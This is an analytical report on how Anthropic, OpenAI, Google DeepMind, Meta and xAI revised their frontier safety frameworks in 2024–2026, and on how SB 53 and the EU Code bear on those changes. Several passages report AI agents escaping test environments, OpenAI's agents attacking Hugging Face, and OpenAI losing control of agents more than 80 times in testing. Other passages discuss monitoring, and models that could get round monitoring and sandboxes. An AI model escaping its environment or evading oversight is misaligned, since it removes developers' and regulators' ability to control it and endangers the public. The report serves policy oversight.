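| Outside review | Anthropic seeks expert input | Anthropic must obtain a public review if a report covers a "highly capable" model and omits important information | Strengthening |

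Anthropic still commits to a delay in only two narrow cases. In the first, it has a "highly capable" model, or is about to have one, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. For now, "highly capable" means that the model crosses the threshold for automated research. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic would then match their safeguards before going ahead. Neither case covers the situation Anthropic said it was preparing for, in which several companies are close together and one of them is careless.

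Anthropic offered more transparency in return. Its new Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals that are "not hard commitments", though Anthropic promises to grade itself against them. In each Risk Report, it must say whether a model's benefits justify its risks and acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. If the comparison with rivals is a major reason for going ahead, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must approve the report. Williams and Freund welcomed these additions but pointed out that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

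### From version 3.0 to version 3.4

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows that the company had particular trouble with the threshold for automated research. Version 3.0 set this at a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could refer either to the pace of progress or to researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic chose the pace of progress. This is the more lenient reading, because doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the pace of progress. Anthropic said on its website that the edit did not significantly change the policy's substance, although the changelog describes "some substantive changes".

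In July Anthropic narrowed the threshold again. AI tools might double the pace of progress compared with what it would be without them, while other sources of progress slow down and the overall pace stays the same. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because the trend would not necessarily accelerate. It conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The May revision of the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapon extended it to less destructive weapons but seems to demand more of the model. Previously, a model crossed the threshold by significantly helping, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Now the damage need only be comparable to that of COVID-19, but the model has to replace a scarce specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds in the world, through the whole process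 of designing and deploying the weapon.

Other edits changed who can check Anthropic's work. The April revisions let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. In July, Anthropic agreed to disclose every redaction in the public reports, but narrowed its promise of the unredacted text from all regular staff to at least 200 employees. Version 3.4 was still current on 2 December, when Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page.

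In April, Anthropic had also added a line about pausing. In the current wording, it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases that the two conditions do not cover. This does not restore any of the old commitment, because Anthropic could always choose to pause and is still not required to.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main argument is that pausing while others went ahead could make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Williams and Freund think this problem is real. But the old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones, so it could have kept the commitment without having to pause alone. In version 3.0, Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation "has not yet arisen".

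The better argument for removing the commitment, which Williams and Freund attribute to Anthropic, is that a company has a reason not to admit crossing a threshold when crossing it may trigger a pause. They add that using the old exception would have tempted Anthropic to understate how much danger its own model added.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also said that thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish. This ambiguity explains why Anthropic struggled to persuade governments and competitors to act. It's a weaker reason for dropping the pause,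 because Anthropic already had a workable approach for its own models, which was to add the safeguards whenever it couldn't rule out that a model had crossed the threshold.

Anthropic's last reason was that no company could meet the highest security requirements alone, and it cited RAND's judgement that security level 5 is "currently not possible". Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, made the same point about level 5. However, the standard that Anthropic turned into a recommendation was roughly level 4, which may be achievable even if level 5 is not. Anthropic might still be right that reaching level 4 in time would require a long pause, but that would make the standard burdensome rather than impossible to meet.

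### Was it a broken promise?

Williams and Freund report that some people lost trust in Anthropic because it had made the commitment look more binding than it was. They quote Karnofsky, who considered the change the biggest in version 3.0 and described it as a move away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause. The policy's first lines called it a public commitment, so "implied" is too weak a word. Even the changelog in version 3.0 describes the 2024 edition as maintaining "our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards.

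On the other hand, Anthropic always called the policy a living document, and there is no public evidence that it was required to pause when it dropped the commitment. It therefore withdrew the promise before it had to act on it, rather than breaking it. The commitment still was not durable, because Anthropic removed it when it expected keeping it to become burdensome. Claude Opus 4.6 was already close to one related threshold, the ability to do the job of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February, two weeks before version 3.0 removed that threshold, Anthropic determined that the model did not have this ability, but said that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Anthropic had at least published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which covered some of what the old policy would have required.

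Williams and Freund found that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguards, which agrees with the text, in which the company promised to keep its ASL-3 protections. They were unhappy at first about the loss of the pause commitment but came to a more positive view, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They concluded that being honest about constraints was better than keeping commitments the company would not follow. That is a reasonable defence of version 3.0, but it also means two specialists had doubted the best-known commitment in any safety framework while it was still in force.

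### What SB 53 did

SB 53 had been in force for less than eight weeks when Anthropic dropped the commitment, but the law probably did not require the company to explain why. Its duty to justify changes covers Anthropic's SB 53 compliance document, and the company repeated in a footnote to version 3.0 of its voluntary policy that it deals with SB 53 separately. The attorney general could point to another line, where Anthropic concedes that the voluntary policy "may serve some regulatory requirements", but this would be a weak basis for a case.

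Anthropic published its reasons on the day the new policy took effect, which would probably have satisfied SB 53. There is no sign that the law delayed the change. The law did not bring the change to light either, since the public learned of it from Anthropic's own announcement.

The law may have influenced what replaced the commitment. Anthropic wrote that the roadmap's "nonbinding but publicly-declared" goals borrow from the transparency approach it had been promoting for legislation. Williams and Freund note that the Risk Reports contain much the same information as the risk summaries that SB 53 and the EU Code require companies to send to officials. The reports therefore required less new work from Anthropic than they might seem to, but they make public what the laws mostly keep confidential.

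SB 53 could have given Anthropic a small incentive to drop the commitment, because the law forbids misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. From January 2026, a company that advertised a pause it did not intend to carry out would be taking a legal risk. Anthropic did not give this as a reason, and the arguments it gave would have applied without the law.

The compliance document did change in step with the voluntary policy, at least in its thresholds. Anthropic revised it in March, within weeks of version 3.0 of the voluntary policy, and again in June and July, just after changing the same thresholds in that policy. Anthropic thus seems to set its thresholds in the voluntary policy, which SB 53 does not cover, and then copy them into the compliance document that the law requires.

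The EU Code limits Anthropic more directly than SB 53 does, because the Code's rule against releasing a model with unacceptable risks has no exception for competitors' behaviour. Under version 3.0, Anthropic's leaders could approve a model despite high risk, on the ground that rivals' models were equally dangerous. To do so in Europe, they would have to call that risk acceptable and defend the judgement to the AI Office.

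### Anthropic at its own thresholds

The best evidence that the old policy affected Anthropic's behaviour comes from biology. In May 2025 the company activated the ASL-3 safeguards without being sure its models had crossed the threshold. It says it developed better classifiers (filters that block dangerous questions and answers) to comply with its policy. This is Anthropic's own account of its motives, and some competitors introduced similar filters, but the step was costly and a specific clause required it.

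In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's second Risk Report. Anthropic revised its past estimate of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapon, though it still rated the risk low. The gap was a more serious lapse than the late tests of 2024, and it began well before version 3.0. The new reporting rules, which require Anthropic to describe significant departures from its stated safeguards, worked as intended here.

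Anthropic has not declared that any model has crossed its higher biological threshold. In November 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would give warning of a sudden jump in ability.

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could use its hacking ability to secure their own software. This was its most prominent restriction on a release in the months after version 3.0 of the policy. However, the policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, an omission that Mowshowitz (thezvi) called odd in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The restriction shows that Anthropic would hold back a model without a rule requiring it, but it is not evidence that the policy constrained the company.

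Automated research became the first real test of version 3. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's first report, in February, did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic had given METR non-public material for the review, although the policy did not yet require a review. In August, Anthropic estimated that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two, which kept it below the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by mid-July. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, METR calculated from the private version of the report that the factor was 1.97, and most of the relevant researchers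 at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold.

On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner found the statement in an amended prospectus but found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic did not identify the future models in the filing or state how much acceleration it expects. METR could not publish some of the forecasts it had seen because Anthropic redacted them.

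Version 2.2 had two thresholds for automated research, the higher of which was a doubling of the pace of progress. Reaching it would probably have required security against state-backed theft. Without that security, Anthropic would have had to pause or openly use the exception for rivals' behaviour. But that threshold depended on what a model could do, so expectations about future models might not have triggered it. Under version 3.4, Anthropic has to pursue ambitious security research, log and monitor all critical AI development, assess its models' alignment and improve its own search for ways round its safeguards. It had already met a goal for the last of these in October, three months early, according to its own *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. None of these steps requires a pause, though Anthropic would still have to delay if it had a clear lead or if all its close rivals had strong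 safeguards.

The November declaration is consistent with both sides' views of version 3.0. Anthropic had argued that fear of a pause discourages companies from admitting that they have crossed a threshold, and it made this admission once a pause was no longer the likely consequence. A critic could reply that Anthropic removed the consequence less than nine months before it would have mattered.

Anthropic nonetheless announced a pause on 30 November. It delayed the release of its latest model by six weeks and limited employees' use of it, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said the company's misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models, and that the delay could last longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part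 2* (2026) presents Anthropic's recent measures as voluntary first steps towards a law he would like to see, not as duties under the Responsible Scaling Policy.

The delay came less than a month after elections marked by a backlash against AI. Over the summer, models from several companies, including Anthropic, had escaped their test environments. Those pressures could explain the delay even if Anthropic had no framework. It is also narrower than the old commitment, which covered training as well as release. Amodei still describes a halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

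## Framework revisions at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Between May 2024 and July 2026, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, removed explicit statements that they would halt development, and xAI removed the numerical limits it had set for releasing a model. OpenAI kept a rule about halting but shortened its list of risks and added an exception based on rivals' actions. All four companies also strengthened parts of their frameworks, mostly by adding risks or reporting duties.

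### Promises to halt development

Google DeepMind gradually weakened its promise to pause work on dangerous models. In its first framework, in May 2024, the company wrote that it "would put on hold" further deployment or development, or add other protocols such as more precise tests, if a model reached a warning level before its mitigations were ready. In February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) said only that its response plan might involve a hold. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, does not mention a hold. It still requires the company to judge a dangerous model's security adequate before developing it further, but it requires protections against misuse only before an external release.

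METR said the previous version, 3.0, still included conditions for halting development. If that is right, Google DeepMind removed them in April 2026 and did not list the removal among the six changes in its changelog.

In its 2025 framework, Meta wrote that if a model reached the "critical" threshold and could not be mitigated, "we will stop development", as METR quotes it. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced that document in April 2026, keeps nearly the same sentence but omits those words. The instruction for critical models is now "Develop with Mitigations".

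The practical difference may be small. In the body of the new framework, Meta promises to continue developing a critical model only if safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate or lower", so it would still have to stop developing a model if no safeguards could do that. But the framework's summary table requires only that catastrophic risks be "within acceptable levels", a phrase Meta does not define, so a manager who wanted to continue could rely on the table.

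Meta changed the rule just as it had a stronger model to release. Fortune (2026) reported on 8 April that Meta had tested Muse Spark, its successor to Llama 4 Maverick, under the updated framework. OpenAI revised its framework at a similar point. In April 2025 it wrote that it was "on the cusp" of systems that could soon create a meaningful risk of severe harm. The timing gives reason for suspicion, although developers also learn at this stage which rules are unworkable.

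OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the clearest remaining rule on when to stop development. If a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI could end the halt by writing that specification itself, and it expected to revise the framework before any model reached the threshold. OpenAI announced a rewrite in August 2026.

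### Which risks the companies track

OpenAI's April 2025 revision removed persuasion from the risks the company tracks (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). It also moved nuclear and radiological weapons, long-range autonomy and self-replication to a list of "Research Categories", which OpenAI studies without setting capability thresholds. Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement stayed among the tracked risks.

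Under the new criteria, OpenAI tracks a risk only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, impossible to cause with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not meet the criteria and said it would handle it through usage rules, investigations of influence operations and support for legislation. A model that slowly distorted public opinion would be unlikely to meet these criteria, however much damage it did.

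The other companies added risks to their lists. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation in September 2025, in an update that Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) presented as an expansion of its risk domains. Meta added loss of control in April 2026, and xAI added manipulation in June 2026, citing the EU Code in a footnote. The Code also seems to have led OpenAI to restore manipulation, which has a heading in the company's 2026 compliance document but no usable tiers.

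### xAI's successive rewrites

In its draft of February 2025, xAI (2025) listed tests of dangerous capabilities with an example limit for each, such as 30 per cent on a set of professional hacking challenges. It wrote the actual limits as "X%", to be set later. Some of the example limits were lower than existing models' scores. For instance, xAI suggested 65 per cent on a test of hazardous biological knowledge on which GPT-4 had already scored 82 per cent. A competitive model could have met that limit only if its safeguards suppressed much of its knowledge of the subject, which may be why xAI never adopted the limit.

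xAI promised an update within three months and took six. In August 2025, xAI (2025) set its limits on dangerous answers and dishonesty instead. It also turned several emergency duties into options. In the draft, xAI "would immediately notify" law enforcement of an imminent threat, and would shut down a system that made a catastrophe materially more likely. In the August version it "may" do either.

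SB 53 then led xAI to lower its threshold for a catastrophe, which is the clearest sign of either law's influence on the four companies' revisions. In August, xAI had focused on events that cause more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. On 30 December, two days before the law took effect, xAI replaced this with the statute's definition, which starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

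Six months later, xAI (2026) rewrote the framework around the EU Code, replacing the limits on dishonesty and dangerous answers with its own judgement of whether systemic risks are acceptable. The new version refers to "risk tiers" but does not set them out. xAI also deleted a passage saying it might release a model if the expected benefits outweighed the risks shown by a particular test.

### Before and after the laws

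The table groups the main changes by revision, with Anthropic's included for comparison. "EU" means the EU's duties applied (from August 2025), and "both" means SB 53 applied as well (from January 2026).

| Revision | Laws | Weakening | Strengthening | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | None | Longer gap between tests; wider exception for rivals' conduct | – | – |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | None | Hold on development becomes optional | Deceptive models covered; stronger security | – |
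| Anthropic, March 2025 | None | No duty to define the next level's tests in advance | – | – |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | None | Persuasion dropped; nuclear and radiological risks downgraded; autonomy and self-replication downgraded; exception for rivals' conduct | Research on models that hide abilities or undermine safeguards; separate reports on capabilities and safeguards | "Low" and "medium" levels removed |
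| Anthropic, May 2025 | None | Security standard excludes sophisticated insiders | – | – |
| xAI, August 2025 | EU | Example capability limits dropped; emergency duties become options | Limits on dangerous answers and dishonesty | – |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | EU | – | Manipulation added | – |
| xAI, December 2025 | EU | – | Lower bar for catastrophe; periodic internal audits | – |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Both | Pause commitment cut to two cases | Public risk reports | – |
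| Anthropic, April 2026 | Both | More lenient reading of the research threshold | Trust can request outside review | – |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Both | No mention of a hold | Lower tier for weapons risks; acceptance rule for misalignment; higher security level | Glossary added |
| Meta, April 2026 | Both | "Stop development" removed | Lower threshold; loss of control added; report with each release | – |
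| Anthropic, May 2026 | Both | Weapons threshold demands more of the model | Weapons threshold covers less destructive weapons | – |
| xAI, June 2026 | Both | Numerical limits removed | Manipulation added; no development or release unless risks are acceptable | – |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Both | Research threshold narrowed | Every redaction disclosed | – |

Without Anthropic, the changes add up as follows.

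| Period | Weakening | Strengthening | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before August 2025 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| August to December 2025 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| January to July 2026 | 3 | 8 | 1 |

Weakening changes fell from half of all changes before either law applied to a quarter once both did. The fall may not be an effect of the laws, because the periods mostly cover different companies. Seven of the ten changes in the first period come from a single revision by OpenAI, which did not revise that framework again before August 2026. Meta appears only in the last period. Of the four companies, only Google DeepMind revised its framework both before either law applied and after both did.

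The count also weights every change equally. Most of the strengthening changes in 2026 add a risk, a report or a security measure, while the three weakening changes all affect rules that could have stopped a model: Google DeepMind's hold, Meta's promise to stop and xAI's numerical limits. The laws may have encouraged this mix. Both require companies to cover certain risks and explain their methods, but neither prevents a company from replacing a fixed rule with its own judgement of what is acceptable.

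A finer count could look worse, as Zhu's did for changes to existing commitments. New commitments make up much of the strengthening column here.

Five companies are too few to show what the laws caused, and they do not act independently. OpenAI wrote that Meta's framework had partly informed its criteria for tracking risks, and that its new reports paralleled Anthropic's. In June 2026, xAI defined manipulation risk in the same words Google DeepMind had used in April. When two companies make the same change, one may therefore have copied the other. The sample also consists of companies that chose to revise their frameworks. By December 2025, METR listed an update for only four of the twelve published frameworks, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. The evidence does support the narrower conclusion that neither law stopped leading developers from weakening important commitments.

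### When "weaker" is open to dispute

Some of these classifications depend on how much the old clause mattered. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious* says the first version lacked firm commitments. Its promise of a hold allowed Google DeepMind to add other protocols instead, so deleting it was a smaller loss than Meta's deletion of an unqualified promise to stop. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that the honesty test behind one of xAI's limits has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, which would mean that removing the limit barely weakened the framework.

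Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected to much of OpenAI's new text but was willing to accept the downgrading of nuclear and radiological risks, because biological weapons worried him far more. The downgrade still counts as a weakening in this report because it narrows the framework's scope.

Revisions that drop one threshold and add another are harder to judge, but they can be compared by which models each version would block. By that test, neither xAI's December 2025 framework nor its June 2026 framework is stricter for every model. The December framework ruled out releasing a model that answers one in ten restricted questions about biology and chemistry, whereas the June framework permits it if xAI considers the risk acceptable. However, the December framework had no limit that would block a model that passes both numerical limits but is dangerously good at manipulating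 voters. The June framework forbids releasing such a model if xAI judges the risk unacceptable.

The June version is weaker in one important respect, because everything it forbids depends on xAI's own judgement. Meta's revision is stricter in one way and more lenient in another. Its old threshold covered only models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, while its new one generally covers models that could "substantially contribute" to one. More models will reach the new threshold, but the stated consequence of reaching the top level is milder. Someone who expects Meta to apply its safeguards conscientiously could reasonably call the new framework stronger overall.

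There is also a good case that Google DeepMind's latest version is stronger. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, judged it an improvement because of its tighter security and its lower tier, which covers models that could help cause significant harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, even if the harm is not severe. The analysis found the new governance section thin.

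### Clauses that let a company follow its rivals

OpenAI's exception applies if another developer releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capabilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened. It may then lower its own safeguards in that area only if:

- it finds that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- it publicly acknowledges the change
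- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

These conditions are demanding, but OpenAI's ordinary review also takes rivals into account, less visibly. When its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. The framework does not apply the three conditions to this step.

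Google DeepMind relies entirely on this kind of routine comparison. If other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, it may conclude that its own release adds little risk. It may also accept less security than it recommends if other developers apply the same level to similar models. It does not have to announce either decision or do better than its rivals.

The argument for such clauses is that they make commitments more believable. If a dangerous capability is already freely available elsewhere, a company that holds back its own model loses customers and influence while preventing little harm, so few people would expect it to keep an unconditional promise. If the company writes a conditional exception in advance, the public at least knows when the promise stops applying, and it remains in force the rest of the time.

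Anthropic's experience counts against this, because its own exception for rivals' conduct did not make its commitment to pause last.

The argument against the clauses is that they spread weak standards. Suppose three companies' filters each block 99 of every 100 dangerous requests, and a fourth company releases an equally capable model whose filter blocks only 50. OpenAI could weaken its filter to block 60, provided it announced the change and concluded that people seeking dangerous help would use the fourth company's model anyway. Google DeepMind could weaken its filter for the same reason without announcing it. The least careful company would then roughly set the standard for all four, and each company could say that its own decision made little difference.

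So far, the evidence that the clauses have spread is stronger than the evidence that they have weakened safeguards. Anthropic widened its exception in October 2024, and OpenAI added one six months later. Meta may have moved in the opposite direction. Under its old wording, a rival's release could automatically take a Meta model below the threshold, since the model would no longer "uniquely" enable anything. The new wording makes it harder for Meta to rely on a rival's release in this way.

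The reasoning behind the clauses also applies better to misuse than to loss of control. A terrorist who can get help from one model has less need of a second, but a model that escapes its developer's control adds to the danger even if others have already escaped. Google DeepMind's framework partly reflects this difference. It lists rivals' safeguards as a factor in deciding whether protections against misuse are adequate, but omits them from the corresponding list for misalignment and automated AI research.

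## The accusations that OpenAI broke its own framework

SB 53's requirement that developers follow their own frameworks had its first public test within six weeks of taking effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first that the company treated as "High" for cyber risk. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of skipping safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required at that level. In September, the group also accused OpenAI of publishing none of the risk tiers described in its new compliance document. OpenAI says it complies with the law. By early December 2026, no court or regulator had publicly ruled on either accusation.

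### GPT-5.3-Codex and the misalignment clause

The February dispute concerns safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, for example by deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI had added filters and monitoring to stop customers from misusing the model for hacking. But OpenAI also requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment" of a model with "High" cyber capability. This requirement covers the company's own use of a model, although the accusation followed a public release.

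OpenAI's staff were already using GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a system for monitoring this internal use that checked the model's activity only after the fact. OpenAI conceded that this monitoring would not be "adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks", the document in which it must show that its safeguards are sufficient. If the clause applied, this concession makes a breach hard to deny.

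OpenAI argued that the clause did not apply. In the system card, it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require these safeguards only when a model has "High" cyber capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to carry out a long operation such as a cyberattack without human direction. A spokesperson said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in proxy tests and that internal experts had confirmed the result (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

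### Testing the two readings

For each threshold, the framework has a table that lists the associated risk and then the safeguards. The words "in conjunction with" do appear in the table, but in the risk column. Under cyber risk, OpenAI warns there that criminals could launch attacks on a much larger scale, and that a model that combined hacking skill with long-range autonomy could get round OpenAI's own monitoring and isolated test environments. The safeguards column does not mention autonomy.

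The framework gives some support to OpenAI's reading. Its procedure for choosing safeguards starts with the plausible ways a risk could lead to severe harm. If a model cannot act alone for long, its escape is not very plausible, and safeguards against it would achieve little. The column heading also calls the safeguards "guidelines".

The Midas Project's reading fits the text better. In the same list, OpenAI limited its misuse safeguards to external deployment and its misalignment safeguards to large-scale internal deployment, so it could have limited the misalignment safeguards to autonomous models too. The framework also lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the arguments OpenAI may use to show that it has dealt with the risk from a misaligned model. This suggests that low autonomy is a way to meet the requirement, and that OpenAI has to make the case in a Safeguards Report. If low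 autonomy removed the requirement, the argument would have little use, because cyber is the only category in which the "High" threshold calls for misalignment safeguards.

One passage is ambiguous about which models need a "misalignment" safeguards report. In its entry on long-range autonomy, OpenAI promises this report for any model with "High" or "Critical" capabilities in a tracked category. Taken literally, this covers every such model, but because the promise appears in the entry on autonomy, OpenAI may have meant it only for models capable of long-range autonomy.

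Outside readers have mostly sided with the Midas Project. The April 2025 post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, written long before the dispute, summarised the clause without an autonomy condition, though it qualified the summary with "probably". According to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, both concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

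### Whether the model was autonomous

Even on OpenAI's reading of its framework, the company had to know whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. It admitted in the system card that it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a test of command-line tasks.

Other results in the system card were mixed. The model completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, compared with 8 for its predecessor, and OpenAI wrote that this suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's AI testing centre saw the model make new findings after tens of hours of work. But the model failed the simulations whose defences were hardest to evade. Irregular, a security company, also gave it challenges that required it to plan and carry out attacks in several stages, and it solved none of them. OpenAI may therefore have been right that the model could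 not run a serious attack alone.

However, OpenAI treated its uncertainty about cyber risk differently from its uncertainty about long-range autonomy. It classed the model as "High" for cyber risk because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. It had no robust way to rule out long-range autonomy either, but in that case it opted for fewer safeguards. The two abilities also overlap, since one way to reach the "High" cyber threshold is to automate entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

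Later in 2026, OpenAI wrote that it had begun monitoring for misalignment whenever its Astra model was used as an agent, including in training and testing, with a security response that could interrupt risky activity. This is much closer to what the February clause seems to require than checking activity afterwards.

### Who should bear the cost of unclear wording

If the Midas Project is right about the clause, SB 53's good-faith exemption could protect OpenAI's public claims that it had complied, but not the breach itself.

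A court would first have to decide how to read an unclear framework. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, which would favour the attorney general. But they tend to read laws that impose punishment narrowly, which would favour OpenAI. A framework resembles both, because a company writes it and the state can fine the company for breaking it. If courts resolved doubts in the developer's favour, developers would have a reason to write vague frameworks.

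OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by amending the clause. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Nolan that the alleged breach was "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 lets a company choose its own plan and change it as needed. SB 53 requires a developer that changes its framework to publish the changed version. OpenAI might argue that its note in the system card was enough, since the note gave the clause's intended meaning and a reason on the day of release. OpenAI promised clearer wording in future versions, but the April 2025 text was still its latest in September 2026.

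### Which framework the law covered

The February accusation assumes that the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's framework under SB 53 at the time, which it probably was. The law required large frontier developers to have a published framework from 1 January, and OpenAI did not publish its Frontier Governance Framework until 28 May. If the Preparedness Framework did not count, OpenAI would have violated the law by having no published framework for almost five months. The company's February claim that it complied with SB 53 therefore makes sense only if the Preparedness Framework counted.

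The May document weakened the legal force of promises that appear only in the Preparedness Framework. The misalignment clause is one of these promises, so the attorney general would probably find it harder to challenge the same conduct today. The change should not excuse a breach in February, when the older document was probably in force.

If the Preparedness Framework was the legal framework, OpenAI also had to publish a justification for replacing it. Its stated reason was to explain how its practices "align with emerging legal requirements". But OpenAI presented the new document as an addition to the Preparedness Framework, so readers could easily have missed that some older promises were losing their legal force.

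### The missing risk tiers

In the compliance document, OpenAI committed to assigning each new model a tier for cyber offence, weapons risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It then released the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the system cards for these models contain no tiers and no sections matching the four categories. OpenAI instead published assessments under its Preparedness Framework.

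OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance and repeated its account of how the two documents relate, but this reply does not explain why the tiers were missing.

The Midas Project's case here is stronger than the one it made in February, because it depends less on disputed wording. If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it did not follow its framework. If it assigned them but kept them private, it might have followed the framework but broken SB 53's separate duty to summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model.

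OpenAI's best defence is that a reader can work out some of the tiers. Its biological and chemical thresholds are almost identical in the two documents, and its cyber thresholds are similar. When OpenAI called Astra "Critical" for cyber risk, it in effect placed the model in tier 3. A court might treat the missing tier label as a minor fault.

This defence does not work for loss of control, because the Preparedness Framework has no equivalent category. OpenAI could reply that it called most of those tiers "exploratory", but that word describes how settled the tiers are and does not obviously remove the duty to assign them. The omission matters in practice because OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face that July. The accusation is weakest on manipulation, for which OpenAI defined no usable tiers and which SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not specifically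 cover.

### What the attorney general has done

In February, the attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing California's laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. Later that month, Attorney General Rob Bonta said he was building an AI accountability programme, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). His office had already ordered xAI to stop its chatbot producing sexual images of people without their consent, a matter unrelated to safety frameworks.

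The Hugging Face attack led to a more public investigation of OpenAI. Bonta announced a formal inquiry in August and served a subpoena on the company at the end of September. *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) says the office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law.

On 16 November, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control, while it missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. He also alleges that the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

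The suit still resembles a case about whether OpenAI followed its own rules, because Bonta alleges that the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies". Under SB 53, such a failure can itself be a violation if the policy is part of the published framework. In this lawsuit, the alleged failure helps support the claim that OpenAI's public assurances were misleading. California's unfair competition law also covers unlawful business practices, so Bonta could use it to pursue a breach of SB 53 without seeking SB 53's own penalty.

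Bonta probably chose older laws because they let a court do more than impose SB 53's capped fine. He has asked for an injunction, a court order that could force OpenAI to change how it tests models. Public nuisance law also concerns danger to the public, which a company can create without breaking any promise.

The complaint also shows how hard it is to obtain evidence. According to Bonta, OpenAI answered his subpoenas with mostly public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. SB 53 gives him no automatic right to a developer's unredacted framework, so he could meet the same resistance in a case about whether the developer followed it.

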